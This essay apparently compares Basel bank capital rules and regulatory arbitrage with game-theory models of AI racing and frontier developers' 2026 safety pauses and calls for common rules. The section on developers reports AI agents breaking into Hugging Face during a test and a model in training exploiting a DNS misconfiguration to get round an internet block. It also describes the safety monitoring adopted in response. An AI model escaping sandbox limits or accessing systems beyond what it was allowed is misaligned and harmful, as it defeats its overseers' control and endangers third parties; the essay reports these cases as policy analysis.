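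The main argument against a higher minimum is that banks may meet it by lending less. Jackson and colleagues found some evidence that pressure on capital reduced American lending for property and to small businesses in the early 1990s, though researchers had more trouble finding an effect on the whole economy. They also note that these findings leave out the benefits of avoiding bank failures. The harm is greatest in a slump, when cutting loans may be a bank's cheapest way to meet the minimum. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee decided that banks needed more and better capital, and wrote Basel III to require it.

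### How banks exploited the risk weights

A capital ratio is also a weaker measure of safety if a bank can raise it without reducing its risk. Because the Accord gave all loans to private companies the same weight, a bank could replace sound borrowers with weak ones that paid more interest and still report the same ratio. Jackson and colleagues call this "cherry-picking" and describe it as the oldest way to exploit the gap between a bank's real risk and the Accord's measure of it.

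By the 1990s banks had found a cheaper method, securitization, in which a bank sells loans to a separate company set up for the purpose, which pays for them by selling securities to investors. This makes the bank safer if the investors bear the losses, but the bank often promises to bear the first losses itself.

In an example from the review, a bank has $200 of loans and $24 of total capital, a capital ratio of 12%. It sells $42 of its loans to a separate company, which raises $40 from investors and borrows the other $2 from the bank. The investors get their money back first, so the bank's $2 absorbs the first losses. If the loans are good, losses are unlikely to reach $2, so nearly all of the risk stays with the bank even though its capital ratio rises to 13.9%.

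The rules required $2 of capital against the $2, as if the bank had already lost it. This was still less than the $3.36 the bank had needed for the original loans. The bank could lower the requirement further by having the separate company make the loans in the first place. Because the bank had never owned the loans, its $2 counted as an ordinary loan and needed only 16 cents of capital. The ratio then rose to 15%, although the bank was exposed to much the same losses as before.

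Banks used these techniques on a large scale. In March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had more than $200 billion of such securities outstanding, not counting those backed by mortgages. This equaled more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans on average, and nearly half for several of them. Not all of this was an attempt to escape the capital rules, because banks also securitized loans for other reasons, such as cheaper funding. But the best loans were the most attractive to securitize, because the Accord required far more capital for them than their risk justified. Securitizing them could leave a bank with riskier assets than its capital ratio suggested.

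A rule change in 1997 opened another gap. A bank needed capital equal to 8% of a three-month loan to a first-class company. If it instead bought the same company's three-month debt securities to trade, the standard charge for the risk specific to that company was 0.25%.

The weights also affected lending between countries. A 13-month loan to a bank outside the favoured group of mostly rich countries had a weight of 100%, while an 11-month loan had a weight of 20%. Jackson and colleagues compared countries with equal credit ratings and found that lending to those outside the group was more concentrated in short-term loans. The Cato Institute argues that this contributed to the Asian crisis of 1997 and 1998. The Accord did encourage short-term loans, which are dangerous in a crisis because foreign banks can refuse to renew them, but this doesn't show how much smaller the crisis would have been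 with different weights.

Nobody has shown that the Accord made banks riskier overall. Sheldon's study of 219 banks, summarized in the review, found that the assets of American banks became more volatile between 1987 and 1994, whether or not the banks raised their capital ratios. In Japan, volatility fell although most banks raised their ratios. According to the review, such results are too weak to rely on. Most likely, the Accord strengthened weak banks in its first few years, and its ratios then became a poorer guide to safety as large banks learned to work around them.

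### Competitive arguments for weaker rules

Basel III has given governments new reasons to complain about unequal rules, and several have responded by postponing their own. The Basel Committee agreed on the last main parts of Basel III in 2017, including stricter rules for assets that banks hold for trading and a capital floor for banks that calculate risk weights with their own models. The floor stops a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below a certain percentage of what the standard weights would give.

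The European Union was due to apply the trading rules in January 2025. The European Commission postponed them to January 2026 and then to January 2027, because the United States had not yet adopted its version and European banks would have faced stricter requirements than their American competitors. Canada had already begun to phase in the floor. Its regulator delayed the next increase by a year and then, in February 2025, suspended all increases until further notice, also taking other countries' timetables into account. This left the floor at 67.5% instead of the final 72.5%. If a Canadian bank has risk-weighted assets of 100 under the standard weights and 50 under its own models, the lower floor reduces its minimum capital, set at 8% of risk-weighted assets, from 5.8 to 5.4.

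A government that puts the Basel rules into effect first leaves its banks at a competitive disadvantage until the others follow. The Basel Committee publishes peer reviews of its members' rules but cannot force members to change them. Europe was in this position with Basel II, the agreement before Basel III. The United States delayed Basel II in 2006 and 2007 while Europe applied it on time, according to Wilf, who has studied how investors reacted to news about Basel III.

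American regulators proposed their version of the remaining Basel III rules in July 2023. It drew heavy criticism for being stricter than the international standard in some respects. On 19 March 2026 they replaced it with a milder version. The 2023 version would have applied its new method for measuring risk to every bank with at least $100 billion in assets, whereas the new one generally requires that method only of the largest and most international banks.

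Estimates of how much capital this would save differ. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*, a law firm's summary, says that required core capital would fall by up to 4.8% at the largest banks, 5.2% at regional banks and 7.8% at community banks. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, a memorandum for banking clients, gives 2.4%, 3% and nearly 8%. These are percentages of the existing requirement, so a large bank that now needs core capital of 10% of its risk-weighted assets would need 9.52% after a 4.8% cut.

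Regulators justify the new proposal partly on grounds of equal treatment. Critics of the 2023 version objected that it required more of American banks than the Basel Committee did, and the new proposal is closer to the international standard. Once most countries use the same minimum, banks can treat anything above it as an unfair burden. According to another memorandum from Mondaq, the regulators also want to reduce the incentive for lending to move to competitors that bank regulators do not supervise. That is partly a safety argument, because a strict rule for banks does less good if the risky loans go elsewhere.

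The American proposal could still help Basel III as a whole, because other governments would lose their main excuse for waiting once the United States had a final rule. But the proposal set no deadline for banks to comply, as Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in May in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*. On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalize the rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

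## When a common minimum slows a race

Simple game theory models can show when two competing banks or AI developers would accept a rule that binds them both, why one might refuse it, and what could persuade it to accept.

### Care or haste

Suppose two firms each choose between care and haste. The numbers below measure how well a firm does overall, counting its profits and its share of any disaster.

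| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 3 | 1 |
| Firm is hasty | 4 | 2 |

A firm with a careful rival gets 4 if it is hasty, because it wins some of the rival's customers, and 3 if it is careful. A firm with a hasty rival gets 2 if it is hasty but only 1 if it is careful, because it loses customers to the rival. Haste is better by 1 in both cases. The same is true for the rival, so both firms are hasty and get 2, although both would get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

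An enforced common minimum helps because it keeps both firms from choosing haste, so each gets 3. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because each firm still gains 1 by breaking its word. The expected penalty for haste must exceed that gain, so if inspectors catch only half of violations, the penalty must be more than 2.

Rivals who expect to compete for a long time can sometimes cooperate without enforcement. Suppose each firm is careful until the other is hasty, and then is hasty in every later round. A firm that cheats gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so cheating is worthwhile only if the firm values each round less than half as much as the one before. The threat of retaliation may restrain banks, which deal with each other for decades. But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that very rapid progress could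 make AI development more like a game with a single round, where nobody gets a chance to retaliate.

### A follower who refuses

Suppose one firm is a follower that relies on cutting its safety costs to keep up. It still gets 2 if both firms are hasty, but under the common minimum it gets only 1.5, while the leader gets 3 as before. The follower refuses the rule, even though the two firms together would get 4.5 instead of 4.

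A threat to deny market access can change the follower's answer. If being shut out of an important market would lose it 1, refusing leaves it with 1 instead of 2, so it accepts the rule and gets 1.5. Any loss from exclusion greater than 0.5 is enough. The follower is then worse off than before anyone proposed the rule, as in the redistributive account of how Japan came to accept the Accord.

A concession can also work. The leader gains 1 from the rule, so it can give the follower something worth 0.75 and still benefit. Both firms then get 2.25, more than either gets from mutual haste. This is possible only if the leader gains more than the follower loses. If the follower got just 0.5 under the minimum, it would want at least 1.5 in compensation, and the leader would rather have no rule. A concession of money or access to technology leaves the rule as strict as it was, whereas an exemption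 brings back some of the danger.

The follower may not believe the threat. Suppose excluding the follower would cost the leader 0.3 in lost business. Once the follower has refused, the leader gets 2 if it does nothing and 1.7 if it carries out the threat. The threat is credible only if the leader has another reason to carry it out, such as maintaining its reputation or protecting itself from the follower's accidents.

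Matschke (2021) examines this problem for banks in *International Financial Regulation*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City working paper. In a crisis, banks that run short of cash have to sell assets cheaply, which lowers asset prices for banks in every country. A country with a large banking sector suffers much of the damage its own banks cause and so has a reason to regulate them, while a country with a small one suffers little of it and would rather rely on other countries' rules. The regulating countries can threaten to shut out the small country's banks, which would protect them from its forced sales but leave them a smaller market to trade in. Carrying out the threat makes sense when the protection is worth more than the lost trade, and small countries that believe the threat start to regulate.

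A lower common standard would not make the agreement viable in this model, because large countries would have to relax their rules. That would make the international market less stable, and small countries would lose more from that instability than they saved.

Matschke also finds that among countries outside the Basel Committee, those with larger banking sectors were more likely to adopt Basel II or III. This fits the theory, but countries with large banking sectors may also have supervisors who can cope better with complicated rules.

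### Equal at what height?

The two firms take equal precautions in two outcomes in the first table, the one where both are careful and the one where both are hasty. A firm that objects only to its rival taking fewer precautions has no complaint in either outcome.

To see this more generally, let *s* measure a firm's precautions and write the payoff of firm *i*, whose rival is *j*, as

$$u_i=a(s_j-s_i)+v(s_i,s_j)$$

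The first term is the business that a firm wins or loses because its precautions differ from its rival's. The second is everything else, including what the precautions cost and how far they reduce the chance of a disaster. A common rule that sets both firms' precautions at *s* makes the first term zero, whether *s* is 2 or 10. Competitive equality therefore requires rivals to take equal precautions but does not determine how strict the standard is, which depends on *v* and on who gets to decide.

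A firm can appeal to competitive equality to argue for strict rules or lax ones. In *Global "Level-Playing-Field" Arguments are Invalid*, Admati and Hellwig (2011) complained that bankers on both sides of the Atlantic were lobbying against stronger regulation after the financial crisis, and that many people in the debate insisted on a level playing field. On Basel III, Money and Banking treats whether the United States should comply with the international standard and whether it should raise large banks' capital requirements as "two distinct questions". The country could comply without raising those requirements.

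A minimum can apply equally to every firm and still be too low to have any effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider of an AI model and the firms that build products on it, all of which can spend money on safety. If the law only requires the level of safety that the firms would provide anyway, nobody spends more.

A minimum safety standard for the provider alone can also fail to make products safer, because firms cut their own safety spending when the provider does more. Suppose a firm wants its product to have a safety level of 10 and gets 5 from the provider, so it adds the other 5 itself. If a new rule raises the provider's contribution to 8, the firm adds only 2, and the product is no safer. The rule has to raise the provider's contribution above 10 to make the product safer, but a rule that is too strict may drive the provider out of the market.

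### Governments that compete through their rules

*Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) formalizes the dilemma that Kapstein saw among bank supervisors. In the model, each regulator cares about the stability and profits of its own banks. It considers the business they lose to foreign rivals when it tightens its rules, but ignores the benefit to foreign banks of dealing with safer partners. It therefore chooses laxer rules than the countries would choose together.

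A common regulator would be stricter, but if it has to apply one rule everywhere, it cannot adapt to countries' different needs. Countries are therefore more likely to form a union if they have similar banking systems and close financial ties.

Dell'Ariccia and Marquez also found that every country will prefer a common standard to independence only if the standard is higher than the strictest country's own. Suppose one country requires capital of 4% and another requires 8%, and each has chosen what suits it best. Under a common standard of 8%, the lax country doubles its requirement and the strict one changes nothing. Under a standard of 6%, the lax country still raises its requirement, while the strict one lowers its own. The lax country gets stricter rules abroad in exchange for stricter rules at home only if the common standard is above 8%, and even then the exchange may not be worth it.

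Competitive equality doesn't determine how high a common minimum is, but the need for voluntary agreement can set a lower limit on it. The Accord's 8% capital minimum was close to what the better-capitalized banks already had, so on this model Japan had little reason to accept it without a threat or a concession, and it got both.

*Governance and Policy Challenges of Forming and Running a Supervisory and Regulatory Union* (Dell'Ariccia 2016) applies the same reasoning to agreements among only some countries. Members' banks lose business to banks from countries outside the agreement, which makes joining less attractive. Outsiders also have less reason to join once members have tightened their rules, because they already benefit from the members' restraint. In 1987, however, an agreement between two countries brought in ten more. The model probably fits this case badly mainly because it doesn't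 include a threat to deny market access.

Competition between governments doesn't always lower standards. Several countries have set capital requirements above those of Basel III. A strict requirement can improve the quality of a country's own banks while shifting risks to taxpayers abroad.

*Level Playing Fields in International Financial Regulation* (Morrison and White, 2009) models countries whose regulators differ in ability. If each country makes its own rules, the better regulator attracts the better banks and leaves the other country with a smaller and less efficient banking sector. A common rule prevents this "cherry-picking", but it has to suit the weaker regulator. The more skilled regulator can keep bad bankers out, so it doesn't need to require as much capital, and the common rule shrinks its banking sector unnecessarily.

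Morrison and White argue that a common rule is better for the world as a whole than separate rules if the regulators are about equally able, and worse if they are not. The choice matters less when banks can get licences in several countries, because a good bank from a badly regulated country can then expand abroad without leaving its home country. Morrison and White (2004) likened the common rule to the 1988 Accord in an earlier version of the argument, *Financial Liberalisation and Capital Regulation in Open Economies*.

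Requiring the same capital ratio everywhere can even backfire. In *Is the International Convergence of Capital Adequacy Regulation Desirable?* (2003), Viral Acharya considered central banks that differ in how readily they let a failing bank stay open. A lenient central bank ought to require more capital, because its banks would otherwise choose to hold less. If it applies the same ratio as everyone else, its banks gain an advantage over those of stricter countries, and the stricter central banks come under pressure to adopt the same bad policy. The same could happen with a common testing rule for AI if one government would protect its developers from the cost of an accident and another would not.

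### A race to build the first powerful AI

The best-known formal model of AI racing comes from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

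A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

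$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or 1, if the formula gives more than that. The following table uses their formulas to calculate the probability of disaster when *μ* is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

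Less enmity makes every case safer. More teams make every case in the table more dangerous, but extra teams can reduce the danger if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information about other teams' capabilities is harmful. When every team has this information, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, so in a close race it is not very careful. This complicates enforcing a common standard, because inspectors need information about the teams, and publishing it could speed up the race.

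An enforced minimum works well in this model. If neither of the two teams in the first row knows either team's capability, each has a safety level of 0.5, wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.25. If a rule makes both completely safe, each still wins half the time but its expected payoff doubles to 0.5, so both teams would want the strictest possible rule.

However, this assumes that a team loses only its place in the race by being safer, so no team loses anything if all are equally safe. Real developers also have to pay for staff and computing power, and they earn nothing from a model while it waits for approval, so they could agree that a rule should bind everyone and still want it to be lax.

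### When both companies prefer haste

A race game by Domingos and Han, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), includes such costs. In every round, two companies each choose Safe, which moves them forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves them forward by 1.5 and pays more in that round. The race lasts nine rounds on average and ends with a prize. A company that has chosen Unsafe may then lose everything it has earned, including the prize, and the risk increases with the number of times it chose Unsafe.

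Let *p* be the risk for a company that always chooses Unsafe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the expected payoffs for companies that always make the same choice:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Company always unsafe | 121.6(1 − *p*) | 68(1 − *p*) |

If *p* is 30%, this is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the first table. An unsafe company gets 85.1 against a safe rival and 47.6 against an unsafe one, so both companies are unsafe and get 47.6 each, instead of the 59 each would get if both were safe. A common minimum would help both. But if *p* is 5%, each gets 64.6 when both are unsafe. Both prefer this to being safe together, so neither would want a common minimum.

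The boundary between these cases is at about 13%, where 68(1 − *p*) equals 59. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, each company does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is safe or unsafe, so companies need confidence in each other more than they need a penalty. Above 92.1%, each company does best by being safe whatever the other does.

The two companies would therefore welcome an enforced rule only when the risk to themselves is neither very small nor overwhelming. The game includes only their own losses, so the public might want a rule even when *p* is 5%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for the rewards, disregard for the danger to others, and the contest for the prize. A rule that binds all developers equally can remove the advantage of haste in the contest. It doesn't make them more patient or more concerned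 about outsiders, so if they write the rule themselves, they may make it too weak.

When people played the game, falling behind made them more likely to choose Unsafe. This suggests that a follower may resist a common minimum even more than its payoffs would justify. Language models played more extreme strategies than people did, so they are a doubtful substitute for people in such experiments.

### Whether a shared disaster deters racing

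Some people think the danger of advanced AI gives rivals enough reason to hold back. In a payoff table from *Against racing to AGI* (2025), two countries that both hold back get 5 each, while if only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint because it is dangerous even for the winner. The paper argues that international regulation is far from unrealistic if governments come to see the risks this way.

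*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It models two players who each decide when to launch a powerful AI. Waiting gives safety research more time, but the other player may launch first. A disaster hurts both players whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares leading with following. At some stages, which the paper calls the "Suicide Region", the players therefore race even though they expect a loss from doing so.

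Suppose that a launch by either player carries a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost each of them 100. Before counting that risk, the leader gains 6 and the follower 2, so leading is worth −4 on average and following −8. A player who expects the other to launch will try to launch first, although both would get 0 if neither launched. A player who is sure the other will wait will also wait, since 0 is better than −4. In this example, the danger supports restraint only if each side can trust the other to hold back, and a credible common rule could provide that trust.

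*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme for escaping the Suicide Region. Participants would pay for safety research out of the gains from the race, and faster safety research would make a launch less dangerous. The scheme resembles a concession more than a threat, but a follower that expects to gain more by staying out would still have no reason to join.

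In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can also slow down without stopping. Each chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed within that range. If that speed is 0.6, two firms that race at full speed get ahead of safety research by 0.4 a year, whereas firms that both keep to 0.6 do not get ahead. Firms are more likely to pace themselves this way when safety research is faster, the danger is greater or they are more patient. They may still race even if safety research is almost as fast as full-speed development. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, pacing is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their capabilities.

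### What would make developers cooperate

Askell and colleagues list five things that make it easier for developers to cooperate on safety: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for a developer that cooperates when others don't, a small gain from exploiting others' cooperation, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates. Two of the paper's three authors worked at OpenAI, and the third was affiliated with it.

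The payoffs in the first table show how these work together. As the table stands, even complete trust is not enough, because a firm that is certain of its rival's care gets 4 by being hasty. Now suppose that stricter liability for accidents reduces this 4 to 2.5 and leaves the other numbers alone. If a firm believes that its rival will be careful with probability *q*, care is the better choice when

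$$3q+1(1-q)>2.5q+2(1-q)$$

which is true if *q* is more than two thirds. If the firm also got 1.5 instead of 1 when its care went unreturned, it would need to be only a little more than half sure. Raising the payoff from mutual care by 0.5, or lowering the payoff from mutual haste by 0.5, would have the same effect.

Drug companies also want to reach the market early, but Askell and colleagues suggest that they don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive. These pressures may be weaker for AI developers, since customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and many of the people it might harm aren't customers. Developers could help by correcting false beliefs about their rivals' work, sharing safety research, opening their work to oversight and rewarding those who meet common standards, while still competing over everything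 else.

The pressure to race might be weaker than it is in these models. Askell and colleagues concede that being first is not always an advantage. A company that arrives later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait to see what regulators will require.

But if a follower keeps racing, a rule for the leader alone can do harm. In calculations for a race between two countries, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a monthly limit on the leader's risk and a delay before it can use new models in its own research. Both make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one, presumably because the follower has more time to win the race. A pause by both countries avoids this problem at first. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the less time a country would need to overtake the other in secret.

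## Frontier AI developers' unequal burdens and their calls for common rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed work on their most capable models in 2026, and both asked for rules that would also bind their competitors. American bankers wanted similar rules in the 1980s, after Congress told them to raise more capital. But the bankers were already losing business to Japanese rivals, whereas the AI companies mostly fear that they might lose business to a rival. In the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic warned that developers with weak protections could set the pace for everyone, but admitted that this had not happened yet.

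### What safety costs a developer

Monitoring is the clearest burden. In July 2026, during a test, some of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. In August it began requiring a new kind of monitoring for some of the training of its most capable models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system checks every token (a word or piece of a word) and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The system adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work takes.

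Monitoring would lengthen a ten-week training run to twelve weeks on the same chips, so a rival that skips it would finish two weeks sooner. (Constantin says the overhead takes up a fifth of the machine, but if it comes on top of the original work, it takes up a sixth.) OpenAI also monitors its model Astra whenever Astra uses tools, such as a web browser. A rival that doesn't monitor tool use could serve up to 20% more customers for that work with the same chips. This advantage is the closest equivalent in AI to a thinly capitalized bank's ability to offer cheaper loans.

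Other precautions have no published price. The Ukrainian outlet UA.News reports in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, has dealt with more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems, and is gradually replacing outside software with its own. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI has cut the training environments of its frontier models off from the live internet. OpenAI has also begun to require "safety cases", documented arguments that a model behaves as intended, and accepts that they slow down its releases.

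Restricting a release costs money too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for hacking ability, which calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI first released it to a limited set of users, which delayed sales to everyone else and perhaps lost some of those sales to competitors.

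Astra also shows why some of the inequality between developers isn't unfair. The companies' frameworks generally require more precautions as models become more capable, so the leader must adopt safeguards that a follower does not need yet. A common rule that worked the same way would preserve this difference. The leader has reason to complain only if the follower later reaches the same capability and still doesn't adopt the safeguards.

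### The pauses of 2026

Three stoppages between August and the end of the year gave the two companies their best evidence that caution costs something.

| When | Developer | What it stopped | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training to prepare models for release | About two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level |
| After 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had got round a block on internet access |
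| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Stricter requirements for the next generation of models |

In August OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company moved resources towards safety at the same time, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both reasons in the first row. The September incident began when a model under training found a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to get limited internet access. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra as well, and discusses that decision in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

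Anthropic's delay was different because no accident led to it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company would wait until January to start pretraining its next flagship model, and would wait longer if its security was still not good enough. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models to making them safe, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time.

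Nobody outside the companies knows how large these burdens were. OpenAI has said its pause hurt its competitive position, according to the Greek technology publication InfoCom in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which gives no figure. The harm may have been smaller than it looks, because OpenAI was short of computing power and could have used some of the chips freed by the training pause to serve customers. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month service, because existing customers were using Astra so much. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) treats this as a second pause alongside the safety one.

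But the shortage makes monitoring more expensive. Suppose that OpenAI's chips could serve 120,000 such subscribers without monitoring and 100,000 with it. If enough people are waiting to subscribe, monitoring costs the company 20,000 subscriptions, or $4 million a month. If the company had spare chips, monitoring would cost only electricity and wear on equipment.

Evidence from the stock market is also inconclusive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety. But according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, his finance chief had already named 2027 as the earliest likely date. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share sale on 19 November. Amodei announced the delay eleven days later, so the price investors paid probably did not reflect it.

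OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of an unfair burden, because OpenAI paused after its own safeguards had failed. Similarly, a bank that has to raise capital after bad loans can't fairly complain that a competitor without such losses avoids the expense. Anthropic has a better claim, because it gave up at least six weeks without having had an accident, and no law or agreement obliged its rivals to do the same.

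### Promises that depend on rivals

Unlike American banks in 1983, which could not escape their higher capital requirement, AI developers set most of their own safety requirements and can lower them if a competitor does not match them. Three leading developers have included something like this option in their safety policies.

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. OpenAI announced in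 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may be changed or removed.

A rival's lack of safeguards can be a sensible reason for OpenAI to relax its own, but only those against misuse, where a criminal needs just one model. If he can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI protects nobody by refusing him, and its safeguards still slow down and annoy honest customers. The argument doesn't apply to accidents. If a rival's agents escape and attack other companies, that doesn't excuse OpenAI for letting its own agents do the same, because two escapes do more damage than one.

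The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* partly follows this distinction. It lets Google consider other public models when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. The corresponding test for models that could automate AI research, where loss of control is one of the dangers, considers how well the safeguards work and how the model tends to behave, but makes no allowance for other public models.

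For protection against theft, however, Google may consider its security adequate if it matches that of other models with similar capabilities. If every developer used this test, they could all pass with equally poor security. Google also warns that some safeguards protect society only if "all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". That is an argument for a common rule, but until one exists it can also serve as a reason to do less.

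Anthropic changed its promises the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The version of 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as a way to keep what had worked and be more open about its decisions. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, was blunter in an interview quoted by PC Gamer, saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

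Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix makes some of the company's commitments depend on how its competitors behave. These commitments mostly concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or would come with a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

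| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it keeps a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong arguments of this kind | To match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
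| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

Anthropic did not write the last row, which covers the case that the other three leave out. That case is the most like a well-capitalized bank competing with a thinly capitalized one. Anthropic does say that it would strongly consider a pause in situations outside the list, and it chose to delay its next model in November, so it has acted more cautiously than it promised.

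The second row is close to an informal common rule, since a developer that sees all its rivals being careful must be careful too. But if every developer adopted the same clause, each might wait for the others to show that they were being careful first. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Banks could at least read their competitors' published accounts, even if these were misleading.

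### Who asked for a common rule

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior people at Google. They said companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

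The signatories made a cautious request for the means to slow down if necessary, and a person could sign while thinking that development should continue at full speed for now. Some signatories went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

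At an OpenAI staff meeting in September, after the August pause, Altman discussed a voluntary pause that rival developers would join. The company also called for mandatory national safety rules that month. Amodei then published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown him how a group of agents could behave if something went wrong. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over a large share of the internet's computers.

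His plan had three steps. First, each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do in banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast unchecked AI could advance. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries, as far as they could verify it. Starting with evaluators makes sense because a developer that suspects its rivals of cutting corners currently has little way of finding out.

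The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected the replies. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to let in evaluators as well. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", though his motive may be partly commercial, because Anthropic is a large customer for his data centres. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct and mentioned his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body, which would write testing methods and work with federal agencies on national security tests.

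Amodei and Altman disagreed about how much developers needed the government. Competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back products, and Amodei thought some kinds of coordination would need official support. Altman said he would welcome a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements", but he didn't think developers had to wait for one, or for an exemption from competition law, before starting on shared standards.

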